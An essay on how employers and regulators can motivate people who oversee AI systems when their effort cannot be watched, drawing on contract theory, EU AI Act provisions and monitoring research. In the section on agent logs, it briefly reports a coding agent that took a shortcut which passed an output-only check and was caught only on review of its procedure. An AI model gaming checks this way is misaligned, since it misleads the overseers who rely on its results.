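# Incentives for people who operate AI systems when they cannot be monitored

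## Operators, hidden effort and incentives

Many organisations now let an AI system propose a decision or carry out work, and leave a person in charge of the result. At an insurer, a claims reviewer receives a recommendation to pay or refuse. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious spot, a lawyer files a brief that a chatbot helped to draft, and a safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car. In software companies, engineers approve or reject the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. All these people are *operators*, meaning that they use an AI system, supervise it or act on its output during a task.

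Employers, regulators and courts count on operators to catch an AI system's mistakes, but they can seldom see how hard an operator looked. Economists studied the same problem in employees, doctors and insured drivers long before AI. Their usual solution was to change what people stand to gain or lose by their conduct, instead of watching them more closely. How well this solution works for AI operators matters because much of the law on AI relies on human checks.

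A *deployer* is the organisation that puts an AI system to use and employs or directs its operators, and a *developer* is the organisation that builds the system. The *principal* is whoever sets the incentives: an employer, a regulator, a court or a professional body. An insurer that trains its own model is all three. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act uses "operator" differently, applying it to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, which are mostly organisations rather than the employee using the system. The Act's "provider" is roughly a developer.

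### What operators are supposed to do

Appropriate behaviour consists of a few acts. The radiologist checks the whole scan, not just the marked spot. The claims reviewer overrides a refusal that the policy does not support. The safety driver watches the road and brakes when necessary. An engineer who notices that an agent keeps deleting the wrong files reports it to someone who can fix it. None of them uses the system for a purpose the deployer has ruled out, so the reviewer does not run a neighbour's medical file through it.

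The AI Act makes several of these acts requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, report serious incidents, and suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk. Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

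These provisions specify what an operator must be able to do but give the operator no particular reason to do it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, similarly found that the draft law addressed the competence of overseers but offered little guidance on what would make their oversight effective. The draft came closest to addressing motive in a rule, kept in Article 14, that two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. The drafters did not explain why they chose two, but Laux suggests that one could read the rule as a guard against bad incentives.

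### Carelessness, ill intent and lack of skill

Incentives can address only some of the causes of missed errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job. The same error can get through because the stop button is broken or because the overseer is untrained, short of sleep or uninterested. Of these causes, only lack of interest is clearly a problem of motivation, though rewards and penalties may have some effect on whether people come to work rested.

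A careless operator wants to save effort, while an ill-intentioned one wants a bad result. Sterz and colleagues, for example, imagine a racist who oversees a university's admission system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. The careless operator gains perhaps a few minutes per case, so a modest reward or penalty can outweigh the temptation. The ill-intentioned operator may gain far more, in money or satisfaction, will try to hide the misconduct, and could pass any test of attention. Against such a person, a principal needs heavier penalties and probably some limits on what one operator can do alone. Better working conditions help less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops about the design of oversight jobs, concludes that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely but may not stop people with conflicting interests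 or ill will.

Many operators who are neither lazy nor malicious still have a reason to overlook problems. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates but also correct unfair rankings, which is possible only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper. A claims reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed per day faces a similar conflict, in this case created by the principal.

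Lack of skill can look exactly like lack of effort from outside, but economists treat the two as separate problems. A penalty for missed errors has little effect on a reviewer who cannot recognise an error, except perhaps to drive them out of the job. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the standard definitions: *moral hazard* arises from actions that the principal cannot observe after delegating a task, and *adverse selection* from information that the other party held beforehand. An operator's true ability falls under adverse selection. Principals deal with this by testing, selecting and training people, and rewarding effort makes little sense until they have done so.

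The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the AI system now does the work that gave them that practice. A reviewer with every reason to be careful could therefore still get worse at the job each year.

### Hidden effort

*Hidden effort* is the care that an operator takes or omits and that the principal cannot observe. The standard analysis is that of Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*. One person, the agent, chooses an action that costs effort. That action and chance together determine a result. The other person, the principal, sees the result and not the action. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), his Nobel lecture, Holmström names employees, lawyers serving a client and doctors treating a patient among the people whom the model fits, and often writes the relation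 in its simplest form:

x = e + ε

Here x is the result, e is the effort, and ε is everything the agent does not control. The agent receives pay s(x) and ends up with u(s(x)) − c(e), where u converts money into satisfaction and c(e) is the burden of the effort. Under a flat wage, s(x) is the same whatever the result, so an agent who cares only about pay and effort does best by choosing the least burdensome effort.

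A principal who could see e could simply use what Holmström calls a forcing contract, which gives the agreed pay for the agreed effort and a penalty for anything less. But he wrote in 1979 that full observation is generally "either impossible or prohibitively costly". Pay must then depend on results or on some imperfect sign of effort, which makes the arrangement less efficient. His example is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, the machine will run before it breaks down. In the numerical solution, when effort is visible, the repairman puts in an effort of 1 for flat pay of 1/4. When effort is hidden, the best pay scheme rises with the running time x, as (1/4 + x/2)², and he puts in only 1/2. A combined measure of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. The repairman dislikes risk, and his pay now depends partly on luck. Stronger incentives would add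 to that risk, so each further bit of effort costs more to obtain.

The Nobel lecture describes some special cases in which hidden effort does no damage. If chance plays no part, the result reveals the effort. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can make the agent bear the whole gain or loss. And if certain results can come only from slacking, a severe enough penalty for those results will prevent it. An invented court case in a lawyer's brief is almost such a result, since a lawyer who had looked up every citation would have found that the case did not exist. A wrongly refused insurance claim is different, because even a careful reviewer sometimes misses one. Nor can an insurer make a reviewer on an ordinary salary bear the whole loss, because the reviewer could not pay it. Contract theorists call this limit on what an operator can be made to lose "limited liability".

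### What an incentive is

An *incentive* is a change in what an operator can expect to gain or lose from an act. The operator's choice depends on how these expectations compare between acts. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with three levels of effort, which cost the agent 0, 1 and 2. With no effort, the agent produces nothing of value. Medium effort produces a result worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances, while high effort produces a result worth 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise.

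Suppose the principal pays 1 for the poorer result and 3 for the better. Medium effort earns the agent 2 on average, which leaves 1 after the cost of effort. High effort earns 8/3 and leaves 2/3, so the agent chooses medium effort. If the principal stops paying for the poorer result, medium and high effort both leave the agent with 1/2. A tiny increase in the payment for the better result then makes the agent prefer high effort, and the principal's expected profit rises from 2 to about 3.5. The agent works harder after the pay cut because it reduces expected pay more for medium effort than for high effort.

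Besides money, an operator's incentives include the chance that someone will reopen a file and the threat to a professional licence or reputation among colleagues. Holmström himself came to distrust strong financial incentives inside firms. One of his examples is the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses.

All these incentives act on people, not on the AI system, which has no salary or licence to lose. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives and enforcement would work on AI agents at all, while Rauba and colleagues hold that the same theory should apply to AI agents.

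### A reviewer of insurance claims

Take a reviewer at an insurance company. For each claim an AI system recommends payment or refusal, and the reviewer either confirms the recommendation or overrides it. The insurer is both deployer and principal, and another company developed the model. Four symbols describe the job:

- e is the reviewer's effort on a claim, between 0 and 1. At 0 the reviewer confirms without opening the file. At 1 the reviewer reads every document and works out the answer independently.
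- c(e) is what that effort costs the reviewer in time and tedium, expressed in money. It is zero at e = 0 and rises with e.
- p is the AI system's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong.
- q(e) is the chance that the reviewer catches an error when there is one. It is zero at e = 0 and rises with e.

A wrong recommendation gets past the reviewer with probability p × (1 − q(e)). This formula leaves out cases where the reviewer overrides a correct recommendation, which Sterz and colleagues point out also happen. The cost function also overstates the burden of effort. In his lecture, Holmström allows that effort may become a burden only beyond some base level, and most reviewers would presumably open some files without any threat or bonus.

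Still, the notation separates skill from effort. A skilled reviewer has a higher q at every level of effort above zero. For someone with no skill, q stays close to zero however large e becomes, so an incentive to try harder does not help the insurer. When the AI system is good, p is small and a reviewer who never opens a file is right almost every time, so the insurer can learn very little about e from the decisions alone.

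### The claims at issue

The argument for relying on incentives is reconstructed from several literatures, mainly contract theory and the study of human oversight. It works only if three claims are true.

One claim is that constant monitoring of operators is infeasible. Monitoring means observing their conduct rather than its results. An insurer's software can record that a file was open for forty seconds, but not whether the reviewer was thinking about it. The claim is as much about cost as possibility, so cheaper monitoring would weaken it.

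Relying on incentives also assumes that they can replace much of the monitoring that nobody can do. Rules, rewards and penalties require some evidence, which has to come from occasional checks. The checkers have incentives too. Laux warns that auditors of AI systems may be lenient with a technology company in the hope of being hired again, which would shift the problem of hidden effort from operators to auditors without solving it.

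The most disputable claim is that explanations of the AI system, meaning accounts of how a model works or why it gave a certain output, contribute little to the design of incentives. Operators may well need such explanations. Sterz and colleagues count an understandable system among the aids to an overseer's knowledge, and Article 14 requires that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do. But the claim is about the principal, here the insurer. To set a penalty or decide how many files to reopen, the insurer needs estimates of p, q(e), c(e) and the harm an error does, and it can get a fair estimate of p by reopening files and counting mistakes. However, an explanation might show which insurance claims the model tends to get wrong. The insurer could then foresee how the error rate differs from file to file, and it might want to reward care more on some files than on others.

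## What it means for monitoring to be infeasible

Monitoring is infeasible when the principal has no way to get usable evidence of effort at a worthwhile cost. An insurer that wants to know how carefully its reviewers read, for example, could seat a supervisor beside each of them, record their screens, or pay a second reviewer to repeat the work. Such methods may fail because the conduct leaves no evidence, because nobody could prove it to an outsider, or because monitoring costs more than it saves.

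### Unobservable, unprovable or too expensive

Conduct is *unobservable* when every record a principal could collect looks the same at different levels of effort. Suppose two people review the same medical report for an insurer, and one reads it carefully while the other skims it. If both keep the page open for two minutes, the insurer can't tell them apart from a screen recording. It may later discover that one of them misses more errors, but it would then be judging results rather than monitoring conduct.

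A principal may also see carelessness but be unable to prove it to a court, an employment tribunal or anyone else who would have to enforce a penalty. Economists call such conduct observable but *unverifiable*. A team leader who has sat near a reviewer for a year may know that he confirms refusals without reading them. But if she has only an impression, he can deny it, and a contract that docks his pay for carelessness is of little use. Holmström's forcing contract, which sets an agreed payment for an agreed effort, requires that effort be provable as well as observable. The employer can still use her knowledge where it has discretion, for instance over promotions or a bonus that depends on her opinion, but only to the extent that reviewers trust her to judge honestly.

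Cost is the most common obstacle. Let m be the cost of watching one review and L the loss when a wrong recommendation gets through. An unwatched reviewer catches an error with probability q₀, a watched one with probability q₁, and p is again the AI system's error rate. Leaving aside any extra pay for the extra work, watching is worthwhile only if

m < p × (q₁ − q₀) × L

Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong, each error the reviewer misses costs the insurer $2,000, and watching the reviewer raises the chance of catching an error from 30% to 80%. Watching is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $20 a file. A supervisor who earns $50 an hour and spends half an hour following the review costs $25, so the insurer saves money by not watching. If the developer improves the model until only 0.5% of recommendations are wrong, watching is worth only $5 a file. Constant monitoring therefore becomes harder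 to justify as the AI system improves, unless the remaining errors do much more damage.

### Too much to read

AI agents increase the amount of work that someone would have to monitor. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, cites a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked the system which two U.S. cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an engineer would need half an hour to read it and could read about sixteen such logs in a working day. To check how well the engineer had read one, a manager would have to read the same log and some record of what the engineer did with it.

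Passi and Singh write about people who oversee agents, not about those people's managers, but the figure is useful to managers too. An engineer who signs off on fifty such runs a day cannot have read most of them in full, and the deployer can work that out from the workload without surveillance. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, the ability to see what it does, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. People asked to oversee a system without these conditions risk becoming "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. Some of what looks like hidden carelessness is therefore a result of the deployer's own staffing decisions.

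A principal also cannot always rely on the output instead of the log. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed a check of the output alone. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's procedure. If an operator had approved the answer without reviewing the procedure, the principal could not have told from the output.

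Some checks take only a moment and leave no record. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, tests an analysis of walking flies by looking at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. Software could log that Ryo opened the plot, but not whether he noticed if the legs alternated. Even a careful look would miss some errors. For example, when an agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot can still look plausible.

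### Private devices and the law

Other conduct is hidden from the deployer because it happens on devices the company does not control. If an insurer's reviewer photographs a claimant's file and gives it to a chatbot on her own phone, she breaks the rules on permitted use but leaves no trace on the company's computers. The insurer could ask to install monitoring software on the phone, but a 2025 Maine law gives employees the right to decline such software on personal devices, according to the Maine Legislature's summary.

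The same law restricts monitoring of people who work from home. According to the Maine Department of Labor's workplace poster, *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), employers must announce surveillance in advance and may not use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or private car unless the job requires it. The law exempts workplace security cameras and location trackers on company vehicles, and violations carry fines of $100 to $500 each, as the National Law Review reports. Fines that small may do little to deter a deployer with a great deal at stake.

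Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) lists California, Delaware, New Jersey and New York, along with Maine, as states with notice, acknowledgment or consent rules. Connecticut has regulated electronic monitoring since 1998, and its expanded notice requirements took effect on 1 October 2026. A duty to give notice hardly makes monitoring infeasible, because an employer who wants surveillance to deter carelessness has to tell people about it anyway.

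Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans one kind of monitoring, the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but not from written text. Fatigue and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so a deployer may use a camera to detect that a safety driver is falling asleep.

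The insurer has less legal freedom to monitor its reviewers, because under the European Commission's guidelines the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud. The insurer could not rely on the exception to scan reviewers' faces for resentment or amusement, even if doing so would save money on claims. The guidelines also treat a person's attitude as an emotion. The Act's recital does not list attention among the emotions, so whether software may legally score attentiveness from a face probably depends on what else it infers.

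The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too, while the Future of Privacy Forum finds the text unclear on this point. This matters for the ill-intentioned operators whom Sterz and colleagues describe, because a principal who fears sabotage would most like to know what an operator intends. European regulators had begun to restrict emotion analysis before the Act applied. In a 2022 case, the Hungarian authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, and stressed employees' weak position in relation to their employer.

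### Who watches the watchers

Supervising reviewers is also a tedious job that nobody can observe. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, built a theory of the firm from this problem of who monitors the monitor. Their solution was to let the monitor keep whatever remains after everyone else has been paid, so that an owner who monitors loses money by looking away. This suits a workshop with its owner on the floor better than an insurer, where supervisors draw salaries. Hiring outsiders does not remove the difficulty, because auditors may be lenient, as Laux worries.

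Constant watching makes the regress much worse. If a supervisor can follow only one reviewer at a time, a thousand reviewers need a thousand supervisors, who need another thousand people to watch them, and so on without end. If each supervisor instead checks a tenth of each person's work, he or she can cover ten people, and the thousand reviewers need 100 supervisors, 10 managers and one director, or 111 people in all. One attraction of such occasional checks, which a later section examines, is that the chain ends. Nobody inside the company watches the director, however, so the director needs some other motive, such as a share in the profits or the threat of a lawsuit.

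### When software does the watching

All these calculations assume that people do the monitoring. Software can track every file and driver for far less than a supervisor's wage, and if m falls close to zero, the inequality above seems to imply that nearly everything is worth monitoring. This objection holds for some conduct.

The case that operators can be monitored is most persuasive where carelessness has a physical sign. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) draws on recent workplace safety research to describe AI systems that can detect whether workers use protective equipment correctly, whether a machine is malfunctioning, and whether the air contains a harmful gas. Smart helmets record vital signs, steps and levels of fatigue. Driver-facing cameras can similarly detect closed eyes or a head turned towards a phone. But a recording has no effect until someone looks at it. Uber had a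 camera pointed at the safety driver in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the footage did not prevent the crash.

Cameras are much worse at detecting whether a person who looks at the road is following what happens there. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable but imperfect automated car on a test track for half an hour, then confronted them with an obstacle that the car would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. A camera that scored gaze would not have flagged them. Some of these drivers may have been making an honest effort but expected the car to brake, in which case they crashed because of a wrong expectation rather than a lack of care.

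Activity logs are similarly useful but limited. With a log, the insurer can prove that a reviewer confirmed a refusal without opening the file. Complete neglect (e = 0 in the claims example) therefore becomes both observable and verifiable, and the insurer can forbid it. The reviewer can then comply with the least effort by opening every file and glancing at it. If glancing raises the chance of catching an error only from 30% to 35%, the log is worth 0.02 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $2 a file. That makes it worth buying at a few cents a file, but full attention would be worth $20 a file.

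In automated review, a second AI model rereads each file and flags the decisions it would have made differently. This tells the insurer about the reviewers' results but not their conduct, and only as reliably as the second model can judge those results. If both models misread the same policy clause, a reviewer who also misses the error will not be flagged. Somebody must also decide which flags are right, and that person is another operator of an AI system, with the same temptation to approve its output without checking. If the second model were clearly better than the reviewers at judging claims, the insurer would do better to have it decide the claims than grade the reviewers.

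Recording more of an agent's work does not necessarily make the work easier to understand. Passi and Singh found that the records are scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and that people often cannot reconstruct from them why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint. A manager judging whether an engineer was right to approve the work starts from the same records. Passi and Singh recommend that developers show the few cues people need to decide when to step in, and that they deliberately add points where people stop to inspect the work.

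Such friction could incidentally make effort easier to observe. If the claims software required reviewers to mark the policy clause that supports each refusal, the insurer would have better evidence that they were reading than any timer provides. The evidence would still be imperfect, because a reviewer could ask a chatbot to find the clause.

### How people respond to being watched

The inequality assumes that monitoring raises effort or at worst leaves it unchanged. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could pass any number of them to another player, the principal, who received twice the number passed. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.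 An agent who cared only about their own points would pass nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so a principal facing such an agent should always impose the minimum.

Most agents passed less when the principal imposed a minimum. In the version with a 10-point minimum, agents passed an average of 23 points when free and 17.5 when controlled, which left the principal 11 points worse off because each point passed was doubled. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's earnings varied in direction across versions, because a higher minimum extracts more from agents who would otherwise have given little.

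Later experiments found a smaller problem. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants in total. Agents again held back when a minimum was imposed, but usually not by enough to cancel what it secured. *Norms and Contracting* (Kessler and Leider, 2012) found that when the two sides had an informal agreement, a minimum that both accepted often did not reduce effort. The game also differs from surveillance, because its principal restricts what the agent may do and sees every choice perfectly, whereas an insurer with a screen recorder restricts nothing and sees only part of the work.

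In a field experiment closer to an actual job, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins, checked the work of some of them and penalised mistakes. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh. Punctuality, which nobody monitored, became substantially worse under both harsh and mild penalties. Theft stayed the same, at 10% of participants. At an insurer, reviewers who resent the software may put less effort into whatever it does not record, such as telling a colleague about a recurring fault in the model.

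How a deployer monitors people seems to affect how they respond to it. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that organisations can expect more positive attitudes if they monitor more transparently and less invasively. Equitable Growth (2024), an American research organisation, found in survey data that monitoring meant to discipline workers was linked to worse health or well-being, while monitoring meant to support them had no apparent link. An incentive scheme needs at least some disciplinary monitoring. These survey results are correlations, though, and employers who monitor to punish may be worse employers in other ways.

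It may also matter whether a person or a machine does the monitoring. Nikolova tested this in October and November 2025 with 2,172 Dutch adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read about the same 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory and rated the job. They rated it again after reading that the factory was introducing continuous safety monitoring by human supervisors (723 respondents), an AI system (733) or both together (716), with the version they read chosen at random.

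Compared with human supervision, AI monitoring lowered respondents' ratings of the worker's job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, the job's meaningfulness to the worker by 0.11, and its usefulness to society by 0.10. These effects are small. Assuming answers varied as much as they had at the start, 0.15 standard deviations is about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. Respondents thought the AI system would be as effective as human supervisors but less respectful of privacy and dignity.

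Having a human supervisor work alongside the AI system did not soften the reaction, contrary to Nikolova's expectation. This hybrid arrangement lowered the same ratings by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. Respondents also did not think that the worker deserved higher pay for accepting AI monitoring. The respondents were imagining somebody else's job, and every version of the story involved continuous monitoring, so the experiment cannot show whether monitored people work less carefully. It does suggest that a deployer who replaces supervisors with software may make the job less attractive, and that keeping a supervisor alongside the software may not prevent this.

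### What stays hidden

Monitoring an operator's judgement is infeasible in principle, because a recording cannot establish whether a reviewer understood a medical report, whether a driver who watches the road is ready to brake, or why someone overrode a correct recommendation. Rereading files and agents' logs is possible but expensive, and a deployer with enough at stake, such as a hospital or an airline, may decide to pay for a second reviewer. Employers can also observe private phone use, but only through intrusions that employees may resist and that some legislatures have restricted.

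Principals are finding it easier to observe whether people open the file, stay awake, keep their eyes on the road and follow the rules on company accounts. They can increasingly reward or penalize these acts directly, as Holmström's forcing contract would. The insurer could dismiss a reviewer who never opens the files and use its logs as proof. If the reviewer opens every file but thinks about none of them, the logs will show nothing wrong, and the insurer will have to look for evidence in the reviewer's decisions.

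## Paying or penalising operators by results

An insurer that cannot tell how carefully its reviewers read can instead pay them more for decisions that turn out right, or penalise them when a wrong one is discovered. This *outcome-based incentive* needs no cameras or timers and leaves reviewers free to work as they like. But care changes the outcome only when the AI system has made a mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the reward or penalty has to grow to keep reviewers careful, and it may exceed what the insurer is willing to pay or what a reviewer can afford to lose.

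### When carelessness pays

Economists' standard account of penalties comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts. A penalty therefore deters someone indifferent to risk if the chance of suffering it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from the offence.

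A careless reviewer gains the effort saved on a file. Call this gain g, let F be the penalty for a missed error that comes to light, and let s be the chance that a missed error does come to light, for instance because the claimant appeals. Careful reviewers miss some errors too, so what matters is how much care lowers the chance of a penalty. If q₀ and q₁ are the chances of catching an error without and with care, a reviewer who thinks only of money and effort will be careful if

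p × (q₁ − q₀) × s × F > g

Suppose again that 2% of the AI system's recommendations are wrong and that care raises the chance of catching an error from 30% to 80%. If half of all missed errors come to light, care lowers the chance of a penalty by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 200. The penalty must then be more than 200 times the value of the effort saved by being careless. If the reviewer values the effort of reading carefully at $5, the penalty has to exceed $1,000. With an error rate of 0.1%, it has to exceed $20,000. The penalty has to be this large because a careless reviewer does harm only on the rare file where the AI system is also wrong.

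Becker noticed that governments can save money on police and courts by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to cut the chance of conviction almost to zero and raise the punishment to compensate. As an AI system improves, the chance of punishment falls whether or not the deployer wants it to. A larger penalty is the obvious response, but it may not work as well as the formula implies. Becker reports that people with judicial experience think likely conviction deters more than a severe sentence, and a reviewer may treat a chance of one in 4,000 as zero.

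### The contracting paradox

Rewards have the same problem. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, called it the "human-AI contracting paradox": the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more a firm must pay people to keep checking it. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, an account of a discussion with Cachon, explains that workers put in less effort because they think a careful review is unlikely to find an error.

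The claims example shows how fast the price rises. Suppose that a reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability e, so that q(e) = e, and that this effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars. The insurer pays a reward R for every correct decision. A wrong decision gets through with probability p(1 − e), so the reviewer chooses e to maximise

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected reward at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the insurer must offer $25 per correct decision when p is 0.02 and $500 when p is 0.001, even though the effort costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents in both cases. Most of the money is wasted, because when p is 0.02, a reviewer who never opened a file would still collect the $25 on 98% of them.

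If a missed error costs the insurer $2,000, an effort of 0.5 saves the insurer $20 a file at the higher error rate, less than the $24.75 it expects to pay the reviewer. At the lower rate, the same effort saves $1 a file and the insurer pays almost $500. An insurer would sensibly refuse such a contract, although the care it gives up is worth eight times what that care costs the reviewer.

The reward costs the insurer less if it replaces salary the insurer would have paid anyway. A reviewer who now earns $20 a file regardless of the result could instead earn about $20 for each correct file. At no extra expense, this produces an effort of 0.4 if the error rate is 2% and 0.02 if the error rate is 0.1%.

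According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes related work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues on the risk that people become lazy when an AI has too much authority.

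A worse system can give better results in the claims example. With a reward of $25, an AI system that errs on 2% of files leaves 1% of decisions wrong after review. One that errs on 4% makes full effort worthwhile for the reviewers, who then catch every error in this simple model. But a system that errs on 0.1% leaves fewer than 0.1% of decisions wrong, even though the reviewers hardly check the files. Choosing a worse system therefore makes sense only if the better one is still fairly unreliable or its rare errors are very expensive.

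Knowledge at Wharton also suggests that firms benefit when people can predict where an AI system will make errors. Suppose the overall error rate is 2%, but reviewers know which tenth of the files contains nine-tenths of the errors. The error rate in those files is 18%, so a reward of $2.78 per correct decision is enough to get an effort of 0.5 on them.

People seem to try less hard when an AI system looks reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so they were not simply deferring to it.

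Operators respond to the error rate they believe an AI system has, even if that belief is wrong. If reviewers think the system errs on 0.5% of files when the true rate is 2%, a $25 reward gets an effort of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Telling them the true rate would cost the insurer much less than quadrupling the reward. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people who overrate an AI system can cut their effort so much that a more capable system makes the joint results worse.

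### Two impossibility results

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that a large class of pay schemes cannot avoid the paradox. They assume that effort becomes more burdensome the more of it an operator puts in, that it catches additional errors at a diminishing rate, and that full effort catches all of them. The operator knows the pay rule and the AI system's error rate and maximises expected payoff. Pay can never be negative. It may depend in any way on chance and on which of the operator's submitted answers are right, including answers to other tasks, but on nothing else.

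Their simpler theorem covers linear schemes, such as a fixed reward per correct answer, and operators who are indifferent to risk. To sustain effort above some minimum, the expected pay per task must be at least

C/p

where C is a constant that depends on the minimum. The proof resembles the calculation for the claims reviewer. When the AI system errs with probability p, extra effort improves the accuracy of the final answers only in proportion to p. Pay must therefore rise with accuracy at a rate proportional to 1/p, or the effort is not worth the operator's while. A straight line that steep, starting no lower than zero when every answer is wrong, is very high by the time nearly every answer is right, and with a good AI system nearly every answer is right whatever the operator does. Checking only one file in ten does not lower the expected pay, because the reward on each checked file must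 then be ten times as large.

A curved scheme can do better by paying little for mediocre accuracy and rising steeply near perfection. For any scheme in which a correct answer never reduces pay, Yin and colleagues prove that an operator who is indifferent to risk must still expect at least

C × log(1/p)

The proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. The rule's slope must then be at least C/(1 − x) at each level of accuracy x. Adding up these slopes from zero accuracy to 1 − p, where p is the error rate, gives a bound of C × log(1/p). This bound also grows without limit as p approaches zero, but very slowly. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, C/p becomes twenty times as large, while C × log(1/p) less than doubles. For operators who dislike risk, the bound in money is higher.

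### Paying for catches or clean records

An insurer that measures its AI system's error rate does not need a single payment rule that works for every p. It can write a new rule whenever the model changes, so the logarithmic bound no longer applies. Suppose it pays a reviewer a bonus only if every decision in a batch is right. With an error rate of 2% and batches of 50 files, a bonus of about $41 produces an effort of 0.5 and costs the insurer an average of about 50 cents a file. With an error rate of 0.1% and batches of 1,000 files, the same effort requires a bonus of about $824, but the average cost is still about 50 cents a file. A careless reviewer would collect almost every reward if each file were rewarded separately, but is much less likely to get all 1,000 files right.

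However, someone must find out whether every file in the batch was decided correctly. If the insurer relies on complaints, it is paying for an absence of complaints rather than for correct decisions. A reviewer who learns halfway through a batch that one decision was wrong also has no reason to be careful with the rest.

The insurer could instead pay a bounty for each AI error that a reviewer catches. The theorems do not cover this scheme because the pay depends on the AI system's recommendation as well as on whether the final answer was right. The bounty must again be $25 at an error rate of 2% and $500 at 0.1%, but the insurer pays it only for catches, so the expected cost is 25 cents a file at both error rates for a reviewer who does not mind irregular income. The insurer also has to verify only the overrides, not every file.

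But bounties create a conflict of interest. A reviewer who finds that the model always misreads the same policy clause can collect a bounty on every affected file, and loses that income if they report the fault and it gets fixed. Bounties also tempt reviewers to override the model on a hunch, unless the insurer charges them for wrong overrides. Yin and colleagues propose a variant, examined in the next section, in which the principal plants errors and pays for catching them.

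### Penalties instead of rewards

Both theorems assume that the operator's pay cannot fall below zero. If the insurer can take money away, it need not hand out a reward on every correct file. Suppose the reviewer pays F for each missed error that comes to light, and half of them do. The reviewer now minimises

F × 0.5 × p × (1 − e) + e²/2

and chooses e = 0.5 × F × p. An effort of 0.5 requires a penalty of $50 when p is 0.02 and $1,000 when p is 0.001.

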